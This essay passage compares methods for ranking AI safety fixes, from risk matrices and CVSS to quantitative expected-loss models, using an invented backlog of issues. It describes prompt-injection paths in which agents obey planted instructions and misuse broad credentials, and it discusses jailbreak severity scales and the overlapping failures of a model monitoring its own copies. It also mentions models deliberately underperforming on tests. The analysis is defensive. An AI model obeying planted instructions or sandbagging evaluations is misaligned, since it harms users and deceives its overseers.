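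Suppose the company numbers its bands the other way, so that 1 is the worst and the lowest product is the most urgent. B scores 1 × 5 = 5 and D scores 5 × 1 = 5. A and C both score 8, and E scores 15. B and D now come first and take nine weeks to fix, which leaves the last week for E. A and C, which were joint first under the original numbering, now get nothing, even though the estimates are the same. If the team adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them, A, B, C and D all tie.

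The ranking also depends on where the bands begin and end. Item E's loss of $1 million is exactly on a boundary. If someone revises the loss to $1.1 million, E's severity score rises to 2 and its total to 6, which puts it ahead of B and D and gives it B's place in the budget. Thomas and colleagues found that a small change in the width of the bands could reorder the risks substantially.

Better design removes some of these errors. The simplest improvement is to make each band ten times the one below it and to add the scores. This works because of a property of logarithms:

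$$\log(\text{probability} \times \text{loss}) = \log(\text{probability}) + \log(\text{loss})$$

When each band is a fixed multiple of the one below it, the band numbers are rounded logarithms, so adding them approximates multiplying the real quantities. Krisper describes a similar method in the car industry's safety standard, where engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, each taken from a roughly logarithmic scale.

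If the company's likelihood bands start at 0.01% to 0.1% and its severity bands at $0.1 million to $1 million, A, C and D score 6 and B and E score 5, so D now ranks with the other large risks. Issues whose totals differ by at least two are always ranked in the right order. Issues whose totals differ by one can still be ranked in the wrong order, and two issues with the same total can differ in risk by a factor of nearly 100. To use such a matrix, the team has to estimate D's probability to within a factor of ten, which is already most of the work of calculating the risk directly.

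### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding weaknesses in a design before anyone builds it. Engineers go through a product part by part and list how each part could fail, what would happen and why. They then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for how often its cause occurs (O), and for detection (D), where 10 means that the planned tests would almost certainly miss the problem. For decades they multiplied the ratings to get a risk priority number:

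$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The number can range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible, so different failures often get the same number. A failure that could kill the driver might have ratings of 10, 4 and 2, which multiply to 80. A mildly annoying fault with ratings of 4, 5 and 4 also gets 80.

Krisper adds that the ratings are ordinal, so multiplying them has no defined meaning, and that the severity scale mixes annoyances, lost functions and safety failures. He also questions whether a hazard becomes less severe because someone can detect it. But detection can reduce the risk if it comes early enough to prevent the harm. For an AI company, the detection rating would still show a benefit of fixing item E that the matrix leaves out. Without logs, staff are less likely to notice problems with A or C in time, so fixing E would improve the detection ratings of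 both.

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations published the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, which dropped the risk priority number, mainly because that number gives severity, occurrence and detection equal weight. Engineers still rate all three, but they now look up the combination in a table that gives an action priority of high, medium or low. The table gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. The dangerous failure above gets a high priority and the annoying one a low priority. If the priority is high, the team must either improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are adequate.

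The table gives a low priority even to a failure with the highest severity if its occurrence rating is 1, which engineers reserve for causes that the design has practically eliminated. An AI company could seldom justify that rating for an issue such as D, because it has little evidence about how often the harm would occur.

### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate the severity of software flaws, on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. The base score reflects the flaw itself. Other metrics adjust the score for things that change over time, such as whether working attack code exists, and for how important the affected system is to a particular organisation.

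Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas of version 3.1, which is still the most widely accepted. If a flaw affects only the system that contains it, they are:

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

The first four letters stand for where an attacker can strike from (attack vector), how hard the attack is (attack complexity), what access it needs (privileges required) and whether another person has to do something (user interaction). C, I and A stand for damage to confidentiality (stolen data), integrity (altered data) and availability (loss of service). The analyst picks a word for each, such as "low" or "none", and the standard assigns a number to it. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place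 and capped at 10.

A flaw like item A might let anyone with an ordinary customer account get the chatbot to reveal other customers' details. The attacker works over the internet (0.85), faces no special obstacles (0.77), needs a basic account (0.62) and doesn't need anyone else to click on anything (0.85). These values give an exploitability score of 2.84. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56) and there is no other damage, so the impact score is 3.60. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5, which counts as medium. If the chatbot were open to people without an account, 0.62 would become 0.85 and the total would be 7.5, which counts as high.

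The calculation leaves out how likely an attack is and how many customers the company has. The base score therefore measures severity in a narrow technical sense rather than criticality, and it correlates poorly with which flaws attackers go on to use, as Shimizu and Hashimoto point out in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025). Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances but usually don't, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

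Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of 270 groups of flaws. It also rates harm to connected systems separately, which matters for AI agents with broad access, as in item C.

### SSVC, a tree that ends in an action

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 as an alternative to scores. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, each with two to four possible answers, and follows the branches of a decision tree to an action. In *What is SSVC?*, CERT/CC, the university's security centre, suggests four outcomes: defer, fix during scheduled work, fix "out-of-cycle" (sooner than usual and perhaps with extra staff), and fix immediately.

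The US government now bases its deadlines for fixing software flaws on such a tree. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritise flaws by four facts: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control it would give them. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four and must check whether someone has already broken in, according to the security company Securin. Other combinations allow 14 days, 60 days or a wait until the next upgrade. Agencies must start following these deadlines by 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules.

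Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations, so the whole policy fits in a short table. Using the table requires no arithmetic on ordinal scores. A manager who disagrees with a priority can point to its row and propose a different action. With a formula, it is much harder to see which combinations a change in the weights would affect. CERT/CC says that two teams can legitimately give the same combination different priorities, as long as each writes down its choice and applies it consistently.

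Someone still has to answer a decision tree's questions for each flaw. When CISA issued its order, it had published the necessary assessments for only 45.8% of known flaws, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity's company sells the missing assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the gap. Shimizu and Hashimoto, who propose an automated tree of their own, also think assessing flaws by hand is impractical for organisations with thousands of them.

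A decision tree also sets deadlines regardless of how many staff are available. Suppose the AI company uses a very simple tree. The team fixes an issue out-of-cycle if a single event could cost more than $100 million or if there is at least an even chance of harm this year. Everything else waits for scheduled work. Items A, B and D qualify for out-of-cycle fixes, which need 13 engineer-weeks in total. The team has only ten, and the tree doesn't show which item to postpone. Management can find more staff or rank the three items by another method.

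A team's choice of ranking system largely determines what it will fix. Hellsten and colleagues cite a comparison of four systems, including CVSS and SSVC, on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four, although the systems should not agree completely because they measure different things.

### Severity scales for AI

Microsoft was early to adapt these methods. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement for AI to the company's "bug bar", the criteria it uses to sort security flaws. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) then announced a separate classification, which the company has since expanded. The current version is a set of tables with no formula. Microsoft rates severity mainly by what an attacker could achieve and partly by how easy the attack is.

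| Flaw | Consequence | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or hostile instructions to a model | Attacker steals another user's data or acts on their behalf, with no click needed | Critical |
| Hidden or hostile instructions to a model | The same, but the user has to click on something | Important |
| Copying a model through its normal interface | Attacker obtains a confidential model | Critical |
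| Working out whether a record was in the training data | The data are confidential | Moderate |
| Getting a model to reveal its operator's instructions | Any | Not a vulnerability |

Item A would probably be critical on this scale, although it was only medium in the CVSS example. Microsoft gives no severity rating to problems with what a model writes, such as hate speech, self-harm and information about biological weapons. It classifies them only as in or out of scope for investigation. Items B and D would both be in scope, so the classification does not help in choosing between them, even though their expected losses differ more than tenfold.

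OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, is developing a scale for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and was still the current version in July. The idea is that a flaw becomes more dangerous when the software around it can act by itself. The analyst starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. In the formula, F is the sum of those ratings:

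$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[\text{CVSS} + (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an attack. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

Suppose item C has a CVSS score of 6.0, the agent's features add up to 6.5, someone has demonstrated an attack and there are no effective safeguards. The uplift is 4 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.5, so the score rises from 6.0 to 8.5 and the rating from medium to high. Strong safeguards would reduce the score to 5.7.

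The formula has a drawback for a team with many flaws in one agent. The ten features mostly describe the agent, not the flaw, so they may be nearly the same each time. With the numbers above, a flaw with a CVSS score of only 1.8 would get 7.0 and count as high. Almost everything in that agent's backlog would be high or critical, in the same order as before but closer together. The scale seems more useful for comparing flaws in different agents. It can also show that the agent itself is the problem. When the uplift is much larger than the original score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy or tools, as fixing item C would do, instead of concentrating on the flaw.

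OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because they fall on either side of a category boundary. Yet the formula produces these scores by adding and multiplying ordinal ratings. OWASP says the lowest safeguard factor, 0.67, is provisional and based on consensus among the designers rather than measurement. It is also working on an SSVC-style tree to turn scores into actions.

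In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The draft covers only cybersecurity. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scores add up to give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Experts can raise the level if they think the rubric underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. This protects against pressure to play down a finding, but it also leaves the rubric's overestimates uncorrected.

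A jailbreak's level can change even when the model does not. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw. A team that uses the scale therefore has to rescore old entries periodically. Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found the AIVSS project, points out that the four criteria leave out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

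### Why organisations keep using scores

Defenders of matrices rarely claim that the numbers are accurate. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values matrices because they keep a workshop on track, present complicated information at a glance and promote discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that companies trying to build human-level AI use matrices to compare risks and decide which to treat first. The NHS wants a matrix that is simple and gives consistent results when staff in different roles use it.

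Scores are easier to check than informal rankings. An auditor can see that the team gave D a 1 for likelihood and ask why, whereas the minutes of a meeting might record only that D could wait. The claim that scores are more consistent is weaker. Everyone follows the same procedure, but the international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists significant variation between raters as a limitation of matrices.

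Talbot also replies that the critics test poorly defined matrices without the information that goes into them, much as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose does not reflect how people use the drug. This is a fair answer to some of the examples, since clear definitions, bands in equal ratios and an extra band for extreme losses would prevent many of the errors in the invented backlog. But even a well-designed matrix discards information that the team had when it filled in the cells, and neither Cox nor Thomas and colleagues found good evidence that matrices improve decisions. The lack of studies does not prove that matrices fail, though companies have used them for long enough that someone could have tested them.

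A team can keep most of the benefits with little extra work by recording its estimates of probability and loss next to each score. It can still show the coloured grid in a meeting, and anyone who wonders why B and D have the same priority can see that one would cost $0.5 million and the other $5 billion.

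## Ranking by calculated risk reduction per unit of cost

A team that has written down a probability and a loss for each issue does not need to turn them into scores. It can rank the fixes by risk reduction per unit of cost and fund whatever removes the most expected loss within the budget. For a single fix:

$$\text{risk reduction per unit of cost} = \frac{(p_0 \times L_0) - (p_1 \times L_1)}{c}$$

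Here $p_0$ and $L_0$ are the probability and size of the harm if the team does nothing, $p_1$ and $L_1$ are the same quantities after the fix, and $c$ is the cost. The arithmetic is easy, so most of the work is in getting defensible numbers.

### From a fault to a harm

Few people could say directly how likely it is that over-broad credentials (item C in the invented backlog) will cost the company $40 million this year. The separate steps are easier to estimate. Suppose attackers make about 20 serious attempts a year to plant hidden instructions where the company's agents will read them. An agent obeys the instructions 5% of the time, a hijacked agent holds a password to something valuable 25% of the time, and staff fail to stop it 20% of the time. Then:

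$$20 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.05$$

This is the yearly probability in the backlog. (Strictly, it is the expected number of losses per year, but the two are nearly equal when small.) The steps also show why the fix removes 60% of the probability. Removing unneeded passwords would reduce the 25% to 10%, which would reduce the 0.05 to 0.02. An engineer who thinks the agents need most of their passwords can dispute the 10%, which is easier than disputing a bare "60%".

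Engineers draw such paths in two main ways. One is the fault tree, which starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If several causes must all occur, their branches meet at an AND gate and their probabilities are multiplied, each conditional on the steps before it. If any one cause is enough, the branches meet at an OR gate. For example, if hidden instructions get through by email with probability $p$ and, independently, through a web page with probability $q$, the chance that at least one works is $1 - (1-p)(1-q)$.

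An event tree starts from the first thing that goes wrong and works forwards. For example, out of 100 hijacked agents, 75 reach nothing valuable, 20 reach something valuable before staff cut them off, and 5 cause the full loss. An event tree is useful when the outcomes differ in cost, since the 20 near misses would also take money to clean up.

Simple trees have trouble with a cause that affects several branches. For instance, a skilled attacker is more likely both to hijack an agent and to escape notice afterwards. A Bayesian network can represent such a shared cause. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Arrows can then run from the attacker's skill to both steps, but someone has to fill in the extra tables.

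### What the calculation picks

The backlog's own figures give this ranking:

| Item | Expected loss removed per year | Engineer-weeks | Removed per engineer-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Content filter misses one language | $0.405 million | 1 | $0.405 million |
| D. Gap in screening dangerous biology requests | $2.5 million | 8 | $0.313 million |
| C. Agent credentials too broad | $1.2 million | 5 | $0.24 million |
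| A. Chatbot leaks account details | $0.8 million | 4 | $0.2 million |
| E. Incident logs not kept | $0.15 million | 1 | $0.15 million |

Working down the list, the team funds B and D, which take nine of its ten weeks. C and A don't fit in the remaining week, but E does. Together, B, D and E remove $3.055 million of expected loss a year. D, which got no funding under the risk matrix with its usual numbering, now takes 80% of the budget.

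The matrix's choice of A, B and C reduces calculated risk by $2.405 million, and the experts' choice of A, C and E reduces it by $2.15 million. This comparison uses the calculation's own measure and assumes that its inputs are right, so it doesn't show that calculation is the better method. The matrix with its numbers reversed also picked B, D and E, by coincidence.

Working down a list of ratios does not always find the best set. If the team had only eight weeks, it would fund B, then skip D because seven weeks are not enough, then fund C and E, for a total of $1.755 million. Funding D alone would remove $2.5 million. The problem arises because a team can't buy seven-eighths of a fix. The more reliable method is to compare whole sets:

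$$\text{maximise } \sum_i x_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i c_i \le \text{budget}$$

Here $r_i$ is the expected loss that fix $i$ removes, $c_i$ is its cost, and $x_i$ is 1 if the team funds it and 0 if not. Five fixes make 32 possible sets, which fit in a spreadsheet. A hundred fixes make more than $10^{30}$, but a computer can still find the best set quickly if costs are in whole weeks and the benefits are additive. If no single fix takes a large share of the budget, funding fixes in order of $r_i/c_i$ comes close to the best set.

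### Which estimates decide the result

D's place depends on a number that is close to a guess. If its yearly probability is $p$, fixing it removes 2,500 × $p$ million dollars, and the two leading sets are equal when:

$$0.405 + 0.15 + 2{,}500\,p = 2.405 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.00074$$

The team should fund B, D and E if the probability is 1 in 1,000, but A, B and C if it is 1 in 1,400, and nobody has evidence that could tell which probability is right.

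The choice also flips if the loss from D is less than $3.7 billion instead of $5 billion, or if the fix removes less than 37% of the probability instead of 50%. A team could easily overlook the fix's effectiveness, because it is tempting to debate how dangerous an issue is and then take an engineer's word for how well the fix will work.

The best set also depends on the estimate for item C. If C's yearly probability is above 7.7% instead of 5%, A, B and C become the best set even with D at 1 in 1,000. B is in the best set in all of these cases, so the team can start on it, which takes a week, while people argue about the rest, and nobody needs to refine B's numbers.

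Single figures also don't show how unsure the team is. The usual remedy is to ask for a range for each input, fit a probability distribution to it, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Thousands of times, a computer draws a value from each distribution and calculates the result. Suppose the team is 90% sure that D's probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 1,000 as the middle estimate and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In about 41% of draws, the probability is below the break-even point, and A, B and C would have been the better choice.

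Yet the range strengthens the case for D. High draws raise the mean more than low draws reduce it, so the mean probability is about 0.0027. The expected loss removed by the fix therefore rises from $2.5 million to about $6.7 million. Even with a middle estimate of 0.0003, the same spread gives a mean of 0.0008, which is just high enough to justify funding D, although A, B and C would be better in about three-quarters of draws.

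This follows from using expected loss, but many people will find it uncomfortable. It also means that anyone who wants D funded can improve its ranking by giving vaguer estimates. One precaution is to agree on the ranges before anyone sees how they affect the ranking.

### Fixes that affect one another

When two safeguards protect against the same harm, the value of fixing one depends on whether the other is fixed. The calculation so far does not account for this. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a second check misses 20% of those that get past the filter. Then 2% of dangerous requests get past both. Perfecting either safeguard would remove the whole 2%. A list that values the two fixes separately would show a total reduction of 4%, twice the risk that exists.

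Partial fixes have the same problem. Halving the filter's failure rate cuts the total from 2% to 1%, and so does halving the second check's rate. Doing both leaves 0.5%, so whichever fix comes second removes only half the reduction listed for it. The team needs to recalculate after each fix.

The 2% is also correct only if the 20% is the second check's failure rate on requests that got past the filter. If the team measured each safeguard on all requests, multiplying the two rates could give a badly wrong answer. Suppose skilled attackers send one request in ten. The filter misses 5% of ordinary attackers' requests and 55% of skilled attackers' requests, while the second check misses 15% and 65%. The average failure rates are still 10% and 20%, but 4.25% of requests get past both safeguards, more than double the 2%. An AI company that uses copies of a model to monitor that same model should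 expect this kind of overlap in failures.

Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If an attacker has two independent routes and each works half the time, at least one works 75% of the time. Closing one route lowers the attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points, and closing both lowers it by 75, so scoring each fix separately undervalues the pair.

Suppose that keeping logs (item E in the backlog) reduced the chance of failing to stop a hijacked agent from 20% to 15%. E would then remove $0.5 million of risk a year through item C's path, on top of the $0.15 million in its own row. But if the team also fixed C, less risk would remain on that path and the extra benefit would be only $0.2 million, so no single number in E's row is right for both cases.

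Nuclear engineers often choose safety measures by ranking components by how much each contributes to total risk, fixing the worst, and repeating until the money runs out. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) compared this method with choosing all the measures together, using a published case about the airlock of a Canadian-designed nuclear plant. Choosing them together left considerably less risk at several levels of spending.

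*Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2019) later extended the method to accidents that develop over time. Its example was a vapour cloud that ignited at an Illinois factory in 2006 and killed one person. The analysis can produce several sets of measures that are each best in some respect, so the researchers count how many of those sets include each measure. The firm can then fund the measures that are in every set, drop those that are in none, and debate only the rest. Both papers show what the method would recommend for a modelled system, which is weaker evidence than a record of accidents it prevented.

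Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, adds that a priority list can't account for correlations between the uncertain benefits of different fixes. For example, two fixes might rely on the same new classifier and both fail if it performs poorly. This doesn't matter if a team cares only about average loss, because average benefits add up whether or not they are correlated. But a team that also wants to avoid a very bad year should choose fixes that are less likely to fail together. Cox concludes that scoring systems in many fields, including the rating of software flaws, make worse recommendations than they could because they ignore these correlations.

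### Risk models built for AI

The most developed attempt to calculate AI risks in this way comes from SaferAI, an organisation that also rates AI companies on their risk management. Its method has six steps, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out in full. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick measures of AI ability, such as scores on standard tests, and ask experts how each step would change if attackers had an AI with a given score. Finally, a simulation on a Bayesian network combines the answers. For misuse, the risk in each scenario is:

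$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. A test with one reviewer is weak evidence, but any safety team has the resources to repeat it.

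*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms, which has ten factors and required up to 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

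The researchers tried both methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The researchers give two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead or slow down capable attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Narrowing a lopsided range lowers its mean, just as widening the range for item D raised it, so part of the apparent fall in risk comes from how the simulated experts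 expressed uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues also used sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the result, to see where further research would help most. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so the analysis did not single out one to investigate. The results by attack stage were somewhat more useful because they suggest where defenders might concentrate. Across the scenarios, AI tended to help attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, although the pattern varied a lot.

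They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to put first. That is reasonable if the simulated experts' estimates are off by a similar factor in every scenario. Nobody knows whether they are, because only one scenario has human estimates to compare them with.

A second proposal adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate risk by tracing sequences of failures. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that an engineer can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network has no such parts to measure separately. They therefore start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace each of these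 to possible harms in society. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in bands that each span about a factor of ten, record their reasons in a workbook, and get a report card.

When data are scarce, wide bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, and they are enough to separate items that differ a thousandfold. They would not settle the ranking of the invented backlog, because the break-even point for D is inside the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

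Neither project reports that an AI developer has used its method to order fixes. SaferAI lists the allocation of scarce mitigation resources as a use for its models, but its main examples are for people defending against cyberattacks. In July 2026, outside researchers used the method to propose common thresholds at which AI companies would have to act (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). They set the cyber inputs themselves, for illustration, and found the evidence on biological misuse too thin to support any number. An AI company trying to calculate item D would have the same difficulty.

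Companies also face little outside pressure to make such calculations. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions. In practice, commercial considerations seem to matter more than any of these estimates. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of AI agents, who tended to prioritise risks that threatened a product's performance, launch, legal compliance or adoption. Ten described mitigation as competing with business priorities.

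### What numbers make possible

People can notice when a numerical estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times as much cybercrime damage. If damage does not rise, the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage could fit almost any outcome. Item B's estimate can be checked in the same way, since a harm that is given a yearly probability of 0.9 but does not occur for three years almost certainly had a lower one. Item D's estimate is much harder to check. The chance of a year without the harm is 99.9% if D's probability is 1 in 1,000 and 99% if it is 1 in 100, so the company would learn almost nothing from such a year. It could still test one of the steps, such as how often its screening misses a dangerous request.

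Putting numbers on risks also shows what people disagree about. An earlier SaferAI article, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, describes a kind of argument its staff often had. One person says a set of safeguards is too weak because a disaster is quite likely. The other puts the chance at 5% and, when asked, says that is acceptable. They may partly disagree about the odds, but they also disagree about how much risk to accept, and no further testing of the AI could settle that.

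The article also argues that a company which sets a capability threshold has already accepted some level of risk without stating it. The same is true of a team choosing which fixes to fund from a backlog. If the team funds A, B and C, it is acting as if D's probability were below 0.00074, given its other figures. That may be a sensible view, or the team may have a reason other than expected loss, such as a promise to customers about their account details. But nobody will know that the decision depended on D's probability unless someone does the calculation.

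A common unit also lets people compare items as different as A and D, and compare risks with those in other industries, which verbal descriptions do not allow. Under US aviation guidance, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours.

Ranking fixes this way does not require an elaborate model. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends simple quantitative models, together with managers' review and judgement, for security threats, where attacks are rare and attackers plan around defences. The backlog table is about that simple, with four numbers per item. By contrast, SaferAI's human experts needed up to a month of part-time work for one model.

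### Thin data, changing models and adaptive attackers

Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from decades of records on pumps and valves. Many AI harms have no history, so the inputs come from experts, and Ziosi and colleagues say the limits of expert estimates for frontier AI remain underexplored. Even cybercrime, which has plenty of history, has incomplete records because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often stay silent.

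The usual reply is that refusing to estimate does not produce better data, and that a team which ranks by discussion relies on the same experts. This is a good answer to the claim that numbers are uniquely unreliable, but it doesn't make them reliable. To deal with this, a team can check only whether its range for an item falls clearly on one side of the break-even point. If it does, a rough estimate is enough. If it doesn't, as with D, the calculation has shown that the choice is a judgement call.

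AI systems also change faster than power stations. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing them to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. SaferAI addresses this by tying its estimates to test scores, so that when a new model scores higher, an analyst can update the risk estimate without asking the experts again. This works only until models reach the maximum score. The "current" results in SaferAI's study describe the AI of October 2025, when the best score on one of its two tests was 55%, and are now well out of date.

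The value of a fix also depends on how long it lasts. If restricting credentials (item C) stays effective for three years, it removes $3.6 million of risk in total, or $0.72 million per engineer-week. If the team has to redo the content filter (item B) for each new model, every six months, fixing B once removes only about $0.2 million, and B drops from the top of the list to near the bottom. The formula can easily include how long each fix lasts, but a table of yearly figures doesn't show it.

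Attackers might respond to a fix by trying more often, or by giving up and looking for an easier target. Taking away the agents' unneeded passwords cuts the success rate per attempt by 60%, but an increase from 20 to 50 attempts a year would return the expected loss to its original level. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, and the cyber models also leave out how defenders might respond. A team can test whether its ranking holds under both attacker reactions. It can also estimate the expected loss across all routes to the same harm, so that a fix gets no credit for moving attackers from one open route to another.

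A less familiar problem is that a model may score below its real ability on tests, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because it is deliberately holding back. Every estimate that relies on those scores is then too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such low scores would outweigh any other input if their models included it. In the backlog, the error would affect D much more than A, because the company can estimate A's leaks from past cases. It would therefore distort the order as well as the total.

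Expected loss is also hard to use when a harm has no upper limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite. Any fix that reduced that chance at all would then outrank every ordinary fix, and expected loss could not distinguish between two such fixes. If both address the same catastrophe, the team can compare them by how much each reduces its probability per week of work, because the size of the catastrophe cancels out. Comparing such a fix with item A still requires a finite figure for the catastrophe, and some people will reject any figure.

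In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five older industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five use probabilities for most risks but set fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI but concede that developers cannot yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they do not understand.

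## Fixing the most severe issues first, whatever their likelihood

The fixed requirements in industries such as nuclear power and aviation reflect a belief that some issues should be exempt from ranking. If a failure could kill thousands of people, a company should deal with it first, however many cheap and useful fixes it could make instead. Companies and regulators apply this idea through severity bands, thresholds that stop work, and a British legal rule about when a risk is low enough.

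### Severity first, with likelihood as a tie-breaker

In the simplest version, a team sorts issues into severity bands and works down from the top, using likelihood only to order issues within a band. With the severity bands from the risk matrix, the order for the invented backlog is D, C, A, B, E. B and E share the lowest band, and B comes first because its harm is more likely. Fixing D takes eight of the team's ten weeks, which leaves too little time for C or A, so the team fixes B and E instead.

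Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost gave the same three fixes, but that result depended on D's probability, which severity-first ranking ignores. Even if D had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $5 a year, the team would still spend eight weeks halving that loss. Few people would defend that, so practical versions of the rule require the harm to be at least plausible, which takes a rough judgement of likelihood.

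### Thresholds that stop work

The company in the example might instead refuse to release a new model until its screening (item D) catches an agreed share of dangerous test requests. Unlike dividing up a fixed ten weeks, this gives managers who want the release a reason to lend the safety team more engineers if the fix isn't ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds by what a model can do in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

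OpenAI tracks an area this way only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Item D's $5 billion loss is far below the financial threshold, although a biological attack might qualify by its casualties. Beyond plausibility, OpenAI considers likelihood only later, when it judges whether its safeguards have made the risk small enough.

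The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, also relies on thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies define "systemic risk tiers" based on what their models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Companies also add a safety margin, in case tests have underestimated the model or safeguards fail. They may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

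The companies themselves decide what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have to decide in advance, so they can't simply relax their standards when a release is due. They can still revise their frameworks, but they must record what they changed and why.

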